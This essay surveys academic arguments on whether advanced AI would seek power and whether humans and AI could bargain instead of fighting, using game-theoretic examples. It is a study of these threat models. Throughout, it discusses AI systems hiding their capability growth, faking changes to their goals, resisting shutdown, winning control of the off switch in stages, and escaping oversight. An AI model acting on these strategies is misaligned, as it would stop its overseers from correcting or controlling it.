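Thorstad separates three claims. The most modest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest is that many would pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. In his statement of the convergence thesis, Bostrom infers from the usefulness of power that agents will pursue it, but he doesn't say how much they will pursue. Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim.

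He uses money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to sometimes compromising these values, but not to abandoning them for a large gain. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it values only chess.

Scruples could change the result for the proof-searching AI. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning a conflict and the other figures are as before: 70 proofs from cooperation, none from a failed attempt, and 5 lost in the fighting.

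| The AI's attitude to disempowering people | Value of trying, if victory brings 100 proofs | Value of trying, if victory brings 10,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 85, so it fights | 8,995, so it fights |
| Considers it as bad as losing 20 proofs | 67, so it cooperates | 8,977, so it fights |
| Refuses whatever the gain | It cooperates | It cooperates |

If an AI's scruples carry only a fixed weight, they protect people only while the AI has little to gain from conflict. Thorstad recognizes this danger, which he calls "rapid swamping", but thinks that people who expect a catastrophe must show that AIs will be like this. Showing that an AI's goals will be slightly wrong isn't enough. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have a goal its designers didn't intend, but no obvious reason to overthrow them.

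Russell offers a more worrying example, in which people tell a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer suggests that present training can teach a model why the plan is wrong, but it is weak evidence of what a far more powerful AI would do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes between understanding moral reasons and being moved by them, and he thinks nobody should assume that a superintelligent AI would lack either.

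### What the option-keeping theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to give the convergence thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between the states of a small world and receives a reward in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted if the agent is impatient. They shuffle a set of rewards among the states, without assuming that any particular state has a high reward, and count how often each move is best.

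Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or carry on and choose one of three other final states. Only the final state matters to it, and the four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down is worth 4, and is therefore the best choice, in six of the 24 possible orders. Carrying on is best in the other 18.

The general theorem compares two moves that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose the futures available after the first move include a copy of all those available after the second, with only the names of the states changed. Then the first move is optimal under at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the second. This holds however patient the agent is. Since a machine that has shut down stays in one state forever, most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also define power as, roughly, how much reward an agent could expect to obtain from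 a state if it didn't yet know what the rewards would be. They prove that states with more options usually give the agent more power.

They then conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this step. An agent in the best position to achieve its goals has power in their sense even if its goal is to save the whales.

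The theorem also leaves out most of what would determine whether an AI would gain from conflict. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it has no human players. People can appear only as a fixed part of how the world responds to the agent's actions. They don't own resources, and they can't offer a trade or threaten to retaliate to influence the agent.

A modeller could include retaliation in the world's rules, but the theorem might then support cooperation. Suppose that if the AI seizes a power station, people cut off its supplies and leave it with two possible futures, whereas buying electricity leaves it with ten. If the 12 futures have different values and those values are shuffled among them, the best future comes from buying in ten out of 12 shufflings on average. Counting options can therefore support either conflict or cooperation, depending on how the modeller assumes people would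 respond.

Thorstad raises a further problem with counting states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offered nine final states in the earlier example, against three for carrying on, the best state would be in Dreamland three times out of four. Either developers could make most AIs safe by offering them enough ways to count sheep, or the number of states is weak evidence of what an intelligent agent would choose. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, since a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same, but that answer would also undermine the argument about shutdown.

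Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the number of ways he could harm her doesn't make him more likely to do so. This argument is convincing for an AI whose training reliably gives it decent values. If training left an AI's goals largely to chance, the number of dangerous goals it might acquire would matter much more. The model doesn't include training, so it can't show how much training leaves to chance.

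### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would be random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would probably do if nobody knew anything about her desires.

Gallow makes three assumptions about how strongly Sia desires each way the world could turn out. On average, no outcome is more desirable to her than any other. Her desire for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. And knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes another. He also treats what Sia did to bring about an outcome as part of that outcome. An agent that likes calculating pi might therefore prefer not to interrupt its work to fight a war, even if winning would let it calculate more digits later.

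If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Gallow finds three tendencies when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions.

One is to leave less to chance. He proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution. Suppose one of three options has only one possible outcome, and each of the others has four equally likely outcomes. Sia would choose the first option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%, because a single random value is more likely to be very high than the average of four.

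Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she must choose between two prizes tomorrow, and changing her desires today would commit her to the first. If she keeps her present desires, she can take whichever prize she prefers. The better of two random values beats a third about two times in three, so she would usually keep them.

The remaining tendency is to prefer choices that lead to more choices. If Sia sees five prizes on successive days and can take only one, the first is her favourite in one case out of five, so she would let it pass 80% of the time. The reasoning is the same as in the option-keeping theorem.

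Gallow thinks these tendencies at most weakly support the claim that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to attack humanity than to take up gardening, but still unlikely to do either.

It isn't clear that Sia's tendencies even favour an attack. The result of a war would depend on how people reacted, so attacking might leave more to chance than keeping the peace. She might also have fewer choices to make without people, because other agents create new decisions. And preferring more choices is different from wanting to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. She would often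 play, since playing may lead to further choices.

Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, but this depends heavily on his assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated. Loving an outcome with 100 proofs would make her no more likely to love one with 101. The proof-searching AI, however, always prefers more proofs, and more electricity usually means more proofs. Gallow's result therefore shows that rationality alone doesn't make an agent want resources, but an AI built to find proofs or make money could still have a use for them.

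Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that dangerous behaviour would probably involve a sequence of decisions, a case Gallow discusses only briefly. They also think his findings about such sequences are compatible with the convergence thesis. Gallow concludes that researchers need to investigate what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

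### Modest goals and nearly human goals

Even an AI that wants more resources might not want them enough to fight for them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of wanting romance in her life. She thinks having the universe would help if she could get it without effort, but the effort required makes taking it over a laughable way to find romance. She accepts that an AI would probably find a takeover easier than she would, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best plan for almost any goal.

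Grace imagines superintelligent AIs trying to increase Amazon's market share. In her scenario, people buy enormous amounts from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone never looks like the AIs' best strategy. However, she assumes that these AIs broadly obey the law, and the disagreement is partly about whether they would. An AI that cared only about market share and could easily overpower everyone might gain by seizing Amazon's competitors.

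Grace also argues that an AI's goals might be close enough to human ones. People disagree about what matters, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse to live under than a human whose values differ from yours. Even people with worse values mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest, though Grace expects incentives to restrain a more capable AI less. She compares learning values to learning faces, where image-generating AIs hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She allows an important exception for an AI that only pretends to share the goals its developers wanted, since its real goals could be almost anything.

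But an AI with nearly human goals might still seize power, as many human rulers have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, while Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing. Hardly anyone has had a safe opportunity to take such control, so there is little evidence about what most people would do.

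Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them.

### How many AIs would have to seek power

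Thorstad's strongest claim is about a wide range of agents, but a few might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the version of the argument that Thorstad quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans. If each AI had a 1% chance of doing so, and developers trained 100 of them independently, the chance that at least one would seek power would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

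That AI might have to defeat the other 99 as well as humanity, which would reduce its chance of success. But many of the AIs in use might be copies of one model, and if that model would seek power, its copies probably would too. How often training produces power-seeking systems, and how strong they are compared with other AIs, are empirical questions.

Another reply is that companies will build AIs with more persistent and ambitious goals than Grace expects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see strong incentives to build AIs that plan and have open-ended goals, and they expect an AI that can plan to recognize the value of power. They also doubt that an AI would forgo power just because it had better ways of reaching its goal. People need water more urgently than exercise, but they still exercise.

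Training on long, hard tasks may add to this because, as Yudkowsky argues, it rewards persistence. But developers can also penalize an AI for breaking rules during those tasks, and an employee who works hard on a long project doesn't usually try to take over the company. Only experiments can show whether persistence learned on permitted tasks carries over to forbidden ones.

The scruples an AI learns from people might also fail when the stakes are large enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite studies in which a tiny amount of further training overwrote behaviour that developers had trained into a model. These studies show that someone with access to a model can remove its scruples, but not that the model would abandon them when tempted. Whether it would is again an empirical question. It is hard to test because researchers can only simulate a chance to take over the world, and the model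 may realize that the chance isn't real.

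## Whether a settlement between humans and AI would hold

An AI with no scruples about disempowering people might still prefer a deal to a war. But a deal protects people only if both sides can agree on it and keep it, and Goldstein doubts they would. An AI has no reason to hold back for the sake of a deal it expects humans to break.

### Disagreement about who would win

The basic bargaining model assumes that both sides agree about the AI's chance of winning a war. Suppose instead that the AI puts this chance at a, humans put it at h, and war destroys a share d of the resources. The AI won't accept less than a(1 − d), and humans won't accept less than (1 − h)(1 − d). A deal has to satisfy both out of a total of 1, so

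a(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − d) ≤ 1, or a − h ≤ d ÷ (1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a settlement can satisfy both sides only if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 60% and humans put it at 30%. The AI will demand at least 48% of the resources (60% of the 80% that would survive a war), and humans will demand at least 56% (70% of that 80%). These demands total 104%, so no division can meet both.

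| Share that war destroys | Largest gap between the estimates that leaves room for a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

In the last row, two sides that were each certain of victory could still agree to split everything evenly. The problem arises only if the sides are too confident. If each underrates its own chances, they have more deals to choose from.

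Goldstein expects humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war, because an AI's military strength is hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of winning. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and they might fight over computer networks rather than territory. Some weapons that work against humans, such as germs and nerve gas, don't harm software. Researchers also understand little of how a trained system reaches its goals, and such systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

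All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but two equally ignorant sides might both guess that they have a 50% chance of winning, so Goldstein adds reasons why their guesses would differ. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data. Many people may also think of AIs as tools that will always obey, and so be certain that humans would win. In the example, they would then insist on 80% of the resources, and an AI that gave itself more than a 25% chance of winning would rather fight.

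Each side may also mislead the other. Suppose an AI knows whether its chance of winning a war is 30% or 60%, but humans don't. The weaker AI would accept 24% of the resources, and the stronger one would need 48%. If humans offer 48%, they keep 52% for certain. If they offer 24%, they keep 76% when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they face a war from which they can expect 32%. If humans think there is a 60% chance that the AI is weak, they can expect 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 32, or about 58%, from the low offer. This is more than the 52% they would keep with the high offer, so they do better with the low one, even though it carries a 40% risk of war.

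A strong AI can't solve this by announcing its strength, since a weak one would make the same announcement. It could prove its strength by breaking into a secure network, but people would then fix the flaw it had used. It might also prefer to look weak if it expected people to shut down any AI they found threatening. People would then offer it too little because it had deceived them.

Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, realistic wargames, and research into what happens inside AI systems. These would make bluffing and hiding harder, and would narrow gaps between the two sides' estimates that come from ignorance about the AI. They would be less effective with people who refuse to consider an AI a serious opponent whatever the tests show. Wargames also cannot fully replace the record of past wars that human enemies usually have. Goldstein also suggests building AIs that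 analyse evidence as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Powell doubts that missing information is enough to explain war. Opponents in a civil war usually know each other's strength after a few years, but many of these wars last much longer. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell concludes that some enemies would fight even if they knew everything about each other, because neither can rely on the other to keep an agreement. Better measurement might therefore make war more likely if it convinced people that an AI would soon be strong enough to ignore any agreement.

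### When the AI is growing stronger

Suppose humans and an AI divide the same resources twice, now and later, and both rounds matter equally. If they fight now, humans have a 70% chance of winning, and the winner keeps the 80% of resources that survive the war in both rounds. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to humans.

If humans and the AI don't fight, the most the AI can give humans in the first round is everything, which is worth 1. By the second round the AI is stronger. If it can dictate the terms, humans will get only what they could then expect from a war.

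- If the AI's chance of winning has risen from 30% to 80%, humans get 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 later. Peace is worth 1.16, so they prefer it.
- If the AI's chance has risen to 90%, they get only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 later. Peace is worth 1.08, so they do better by attacking now.

Both sides could do better than this war. If the AI let humans have everything now and 30% later, humans would get 1.3 and the AI would get 0.7, compared with 0.48 from war. But once the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can demand 92%. Humans have no reason to believe that it will settle for 70%, so they attack. This is a commitment problem, because the AI can't credibly promise to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking.

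The result depends on who sets the terms in the second round. If humans could make the AI a final offer, it would accept 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and humans would keep 28%. Peace would then be worth 1.28 to humans, and they would do better not to attack. But most settlements would have to last for more than two rounds, and 28% in every later round is only half of what humans can expect per round if they fight at the start. The table shows how many rounds there must be for an immediate attack to leave humans better off, if the AI's chance of winning rises once, after the first round, and then stays the same.

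| AI's later chance of winning | If the AI dictates later terms | If humans dictate later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 rounds | never |
| 60% | 3 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 80% | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 90% | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |

Powell proves a general version. If both sides are very patient, a declining side that makes the offers will attack when the other's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d ÷ (1 − d). The same limit applies to disagreement about who would win. With a fifth of the resources at risk, the limit is 25 percentage points, so humans in the table have a reason to attack if the AI's chance is about to rise from 30% to above 55%.

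Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts from one round to the next. If an AI gained strength slowly, humans could demand good terms at each stage while they were still strong, and no single step would make war worthwhile. But Goldstein expects AIs to gain strength quickly, because developers keep improving them with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. States have attacked in similar situations, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

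An AI that can work this out may not wait for humans to act. It would normally have good reason to stay peaceful while it grows stronger, since it could demand more later. But if it expects humans to shut it down before then, it gains nothing by waiting. It might attack at once, with its 30% chance of success, or hide how fast it is improving. It would probably prefer to hide its progress, which gives people another reason to distrust an AI that appears harmless.

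Humans can choose not to make the AI stronger, an option that states facing a rising rival usually lack. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. But a company or country that does this may fall behind one that doesn't. An AI may also want to improve itself. If humans compromised by allowing a little self-improvement, the AI would gain some power and be more likely to win the next dispute.

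### Why the off switch is hard to bargain over

The off switch raises the same problem. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war while people can switch it off, and an 80% chance once they can't. The AI offers people most of the world's computing power if they give up the switch. Once they do, it can threaten war and take the computing power back. The reverse trade fails for the same reason. If an AI installs a switch in return for computing power, people can take the computing power back as soon as the switch works.

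States have faced this difficulty over land with military value. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, can fire down on the other side. A country that gives up the heights therefore loses far more than their immediate value, because it is weaker in every later dispute.

Powell argues that when two sides dispute a prize that can't be divided, the real obstacle to a settlement is that the loser may refuse to hand it over. Otherwise, the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and save everything that fighting would have destroyed. An off switch is such a prize, because people can't hand over half of it. If an AI lost the draw, it would have to keep accepting a switch that it might be able to disable.

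People could also give up control in small steps. Suppose an AI runs in ten data centres, and its chance of winning rises six points with each one that people can no longer shut off, from 30% to 90%. Each step is well below the 25-point limit. Powell discusses a model by Fearon where states bargain over land that affects their strength and never fight if that strength changes smoothly. Each demand is just small enough that the weaker side would rather accept it than go to war.

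That is reassuring about war but not about disempowerment. After the ten steps, humans could expect to get only 8% of the resources by fighting, so the AI would not need to leave them much more. They would have lost nearly everything through a series of concessions, each better for them than fighting at the time.

### The advantage of striking first

Even if neither side is growing stronger, a settlement can fail if whoever attacks first is more likely to win. An AI could secretly copy itself to machines that people don't know about, and people could cut the power to every data centre at once. Suppose the AI would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% of the time if humans did. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of the original total from attacking first, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking.

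Powell regards this as another shift in power. A side's prospects worsen as soon as it decides to keep talking, because the other side then has a chance to strike first. The same condition applies. Peace breaks down if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than d ÷ (1 − d). Here the increase is 30 percentage points, which exceeds the limit of 25.

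Guarding against a surprise attack uses resources too. Suppose humans and an AI together spend a quarter of everything on defences and on watching each other. That leaves 75% to divide, whereas a war would leave 80%, and the winner would no longer need guards. However they divide the 75%, at least one side would rather fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could be so expensive that it drove the United States to war.

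For human control of AI, this means that the resources oversight uses matter as well as its effectiveness. Monitoring would support a settlement if it took up a small share of computing power, but a large share would give both sides a reason to look for a permanent way out.

### Limits that both sides would recognize

If war broke out, humans and AIs might still be able to limit it. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side chooses between total war, which aims to disable the other side completely, and limited war. The AI's payoff is listed first.

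| | Humans choose total war | Humans choose limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses total war | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0 |
| AI chooses limited war | 0 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both choose limited war, but a side that does so alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, each should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

In human wars, enemies often settle on limits to the fighting without discussing them. They rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples include a river, a coastline, and the distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons and between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing from a war with AIs. AIs might have no civilians, cities or homeland, so humans couldn't offer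 to spare AI civilians in return for their own. Data centres may be in human cities, which would make it hard to attack the AIs without killing people.

AIs that learned from human writing would know these conventions, including the Geneva Conventions, as well as people do, but they would have no reason to fear the same treatment in return if they broke them. For example, an agreement by both sides to spare children would protect humans' children, but an AI has none to protect.

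Goldstein suggests creating such reasons. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. They could also borrow an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear war, and publish a list that matches each human city to a computer cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

Both ideas have weaknesses. A territory with its own power stations and chip factories would make the AI stronger and harder to switch off, so creating it could cause the shift in power that people fear. The price list works only if the AI can't easily replace what it loses. Destroying a data centre would reduce its computing power, but if it has copies elsewhere, that loss isn't comparable to humans losing a city full of people.

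### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that both sides gain more from peace. They begin with present law, under which an AI is its owner's property and has no rights. In their game, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

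| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do humans, so they end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that other games might describe the situation too. They chose this one, a prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest to escape.

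The law usually deters violence with punishment, but an AI that already expects people to delete it has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. People could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. Suppose the right transfers an amount t to an AI that obeys, from humans who would otherwise get 5,000. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000, which is what it would get by fighting. Humans prefer making it work to leaving it alone only if t is less than 2,000, and if they left it alone, it would attack. The arrangement is stable when t is 1,500.

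A small change in the figures would make the settlement unworkable. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. Humans could also repeal the right whenever it suited them. The more generous the right, the more they would gain by repealing it, so an AI would have good reason to doubt it would last.

Salib and Goldstein don't think humans and AIs could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. They want AIs to have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. Both sides gain from ordinary contracts. For example, people might give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer cure. The aim is for billions of small deals to make peace more valuable than victory.

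Suppose trade adds an amount g to each side's payoff when neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + g, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000. A side that expects peace will therefore keep it if g is more than 2,000. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 and not nothing. If the other side keeps the peace with probability q, keeping it too is the better choice when

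q > 1,000 ÷ (g − 1,000).

For a settlement to hold when g is 3,000, each side has to think the other is more likely than not to stay peaceful, but when g is 11,000, a 10% chance is enough. Trade therefore lets a settlement hold with less trust, though some is still necessary.

This calculation keeps the value of victory at 5,000 however much the economy grows. That is reasonable if the AI needs people to produce what it buys from them. If the AI could do their work itself, the same growth would also make victory more valuable, and g would include only what the AI gained from human partners. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for much longer than many assume, but, as in the hot-dog example, the AI's gain from trading with them could become tiny.

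Property rights could also speed up the shift in power. An AI that owned money could buy chips, hire people and pay for its defence. Salib and Goldstein answer that both sides would lose future trade by fighting, so humans would have less reason to attack a rising AI. This is a good answer as long as humans expect the trade to continue. If they expected the AI to stop needing them in ten years, they might still attack while they could win. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights wouldn't prevent every conflict.

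Salib and Goldstein treat humans as a single player, but note that a company that switches off a misaligned AI keeps the benefit of replacing it with a better one, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. Under present law, the company also owns all of the AI's working time, so it would lose income if the AI could work for itself. The company might therefore oppose AI rights even if humanity as a whole would gain from them.

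Governments can have a similar conflict of interest, which Powell models with two groups competing for power inside a state. Suppose a government controls 80% of its side's resources while in office and 20% after losing office. It has an even chance of staying in office if it settles with an AI, and a 90% chance if it wins a war. Its chance of winning is 70%, and war destroys a fifth of the resources. It can expect

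0.7 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41

from war, and half of whatever its side receives from a settlement. It will therefore settle only if humans get at least 83%. The AI can expect 24% from war and won't leave them more than 76%, so there is no deal, although humans as a whole would be better off with anything above 56%. Goldstein fears that leaders might also blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters.

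### An AI that changes its own goals

In the two-round example, humans attacked because the AI couldn't credibly promise them 30% later. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might solve such a problem by changing what it wants. An AI that cared only about paperclips could rewrite itself to care about its programmers' wishes as well. It would then keep its promises to them because breaking a promise would damage something it valued.

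An AI that changes its goals would normally set back its original ones, but here it would lose even more if people didn't trust it. In the example, the deal gives the AI 0.7 and war gives it 0.48, so judged by its original goals, it gains from becoming an AI that will keep the deal. Miller and colleagues think such a change usually makes sense only if the AI expects to do better by its original goals, cares how others will treat it, and can let them see at least part of its new goals.

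The hardest part is letting people see the AI's goals. An AI would gain more by pretending to change its goals, or by hiding a program that would later restore the old ones, than by really changing them. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that had really changed would try to find and remove such a program, because it would no longer want its old goals back. But people would still have to establish that the change was real. They have no reliable way to read a powerful AI's goals, and the AI might be much better at hiding them than people are at finding them.

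An AI that can change its own goals also has less reason to protect its reputation. People often keep promises because they will need others to trust them again. An AI that broke a promise could try to regain trust by visibly rewriting itself to be honest.

A sincere change of goals might not last either. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance by each adopting a goal that values both products equally. A third AI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip AI ends up hating paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, although each change seemed worthwhile when it made it. If an AI adopted some concern for people in the same way, people would want a guarantee that it wouldn't later bargain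 that concern away.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI already far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change its goals for others' benefit. The AI would have to promise the change while it still needed something from people, and the change would have to last after it no longer did.

The same ability would make threats more credible. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and one has rewritten itself to hate accepting less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both have done this, they get nothing. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* examines AIs that can bind themselves like this before they negotiate, and doesn't assume that their commitments will be compatible. One AI might have committed to fight unless it gets half of a resource, and the other might have committed to fight unless it gets 70%.

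Conditional commitments could reduce this risk. In one of the essay's examples, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accepts half. A commenter suggests making punishments proportionate, so that two AIs that each insisted on 51% would each end up with 47% instead of going to war. Humans would find it harder to join such arrangements, because a parliament can't prove that its successors won't repeal a law, while an AI might be able to prove what its code will do.

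### Paying AIs to cooperate or to reveal their goals

Some researchers propose a more modest bargain, in which developers compensate an AI for working honestly or for revealing that it has goals they didn't intend. The compensation could be money, computing time, or a promise to pursue some of the AI's goals later. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists compensation for AIs' labour and for not sabotaging alignment work among the things AIs might bargain about.

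Suppose an AI has a hidden goal. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of eventually escaping human control, which would be worth 100 to it, and otherwise it gets nothing, so the expected value of silence is 10. If developers offer it a reward worth 20 for revealing the goal, it should accept if it thinks they are more likely than not to deliver it.

| AI's chance of escaping if it says nothing | How likely payment must be for the AI to accept 20 |
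|---|---|
| 1% | above 5% |
| 10% | above 50% |
| 50% | no chance is enough |

Developers who promise to pay an AI for revealing a hidden goal have a reason to break the promise. Once the AI has told them about the goal, they have what they wanted and can retrain it. Salib and Goldstein note that contracts with AIs are at best unenforceable under present law, so the AI couldn't sue. Developers could give the payment to an independent trustee to hold, or build a record of paying earlier AIs. But a record is useful only if an AI can tell that it is real. Researchers often test AIs with invented situations, and an AI that has learned this may suspect that the offer is another test.

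Offering rewards could also attract false confessions. An AI with no hidden goals might claim to have some in order to get more computing time. Developers could reward only disclosures they can check, such as a flaw the AI has found in their monitoring. But claims about what the AI wants are harder to check, and developers would be asking because they can't easily determine its goals themselves.

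The size of the offer also matters. An AI with a satiable goal might accept a small one, but an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would compare the offer with everything it could seize. If it had a 50% chance of escaping, the developers in the example would have to offer it more than half of what escape was worth, and they would be giving those resources to an AI they already had reason to fear. They would do better to make the offer earlier, while the AI had little chance of escaping and would gain more from even a modest offer than from keeping quiet.

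## How the incentive changes as the AI's advantage grows

A modest offer can be enough to win the cooperation of an AI that has little chance of escaping its developers, and similar reasoning applies to an AI considering conflict with humanity as a whole. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win than the overwhelmingly powerful machines in most discussions of the subject, and it has less reason to try, because a fight it may lose is less attractive than cooperation. Shulman therefore thought that Omohundro's drives were less threatening in these cases than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests.

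### The chance of winning at which an attack pays

Suppose that winning a conflict gives an AI all the disputed resources, losing leaves it with nothing, and fighting uses up the equivalent of 5% of them either way. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, it does better to attack when

chance of winning > share it gets peacefully + 0.05.

An AI that gets 5% of the resources peacefully should attack once its chance of winning passes 10%. If it gets half of them, its chance has to be above 55%.

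Now suppose that the AI has a satiable goal, and that a share x of the resources is worth

u(x) = x ÷ (x + 0.01).

A 5% share is then worth 0.83, and having everything is worth 0.99. The AI needs an 84% chance of winning (0.83 ÷ 0.99) to justify an attack, even if fighting uses up nothing.

| Share the AI gets peacefully | Chance of winning needed: open-ended goal, fighting uses up 5% | Chance of winning needed: satiable goal, fighting uses up nothing |
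|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 5% | any chance is enough |
| 1% | above 6% | above 50% |
| 5% | above 10% | above 84% |
| 20% | above 25% | above 96% |
| 50% | above 55% | above 99% |

An AI with a satiable goal is easy to satisfy, but that doesn't protect people if they give it nothing. For example, an AI whose owners plan to delete it next week is in the top row whether or not its goal is satiable.

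The single insatiable preference that Yudkowsky and Soares expect in almost any advanced AI may hardly matter while the AI could still lose. Suppose 99% of the AI's concern is for the satiable goal above and 1% is for getting as many resources as possible. With a 5% share, it would attack once its chance of winning reached 83%, compared with 84% if it had only the satiable goal. The insatiable preference becomes important when taking more is easy, and Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are of people who see an "easy opportunity" to become much richer or improve the world.

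The same formulas show how much people would have to give an AI to keep the peace as it became stronger.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that satisfies the open-ended AI | Share that satisfies the satiable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 1% |
| 90% | 85% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | about half |

Shulman suggested that if people couldn't make AIs reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands they could satisfy with few resources. The table supports this suggestion for most of the range. People could keep 92% of the resources when facing a satiable AI with a 90% chance of winning, but only 15% when facing an open-ended one. He also suggested that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI would get from cooperating and what it would get from winning. With an open-ended AI that is likely to win, narrowing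 the gap enough would mean handing over most of the world's resources under threat.

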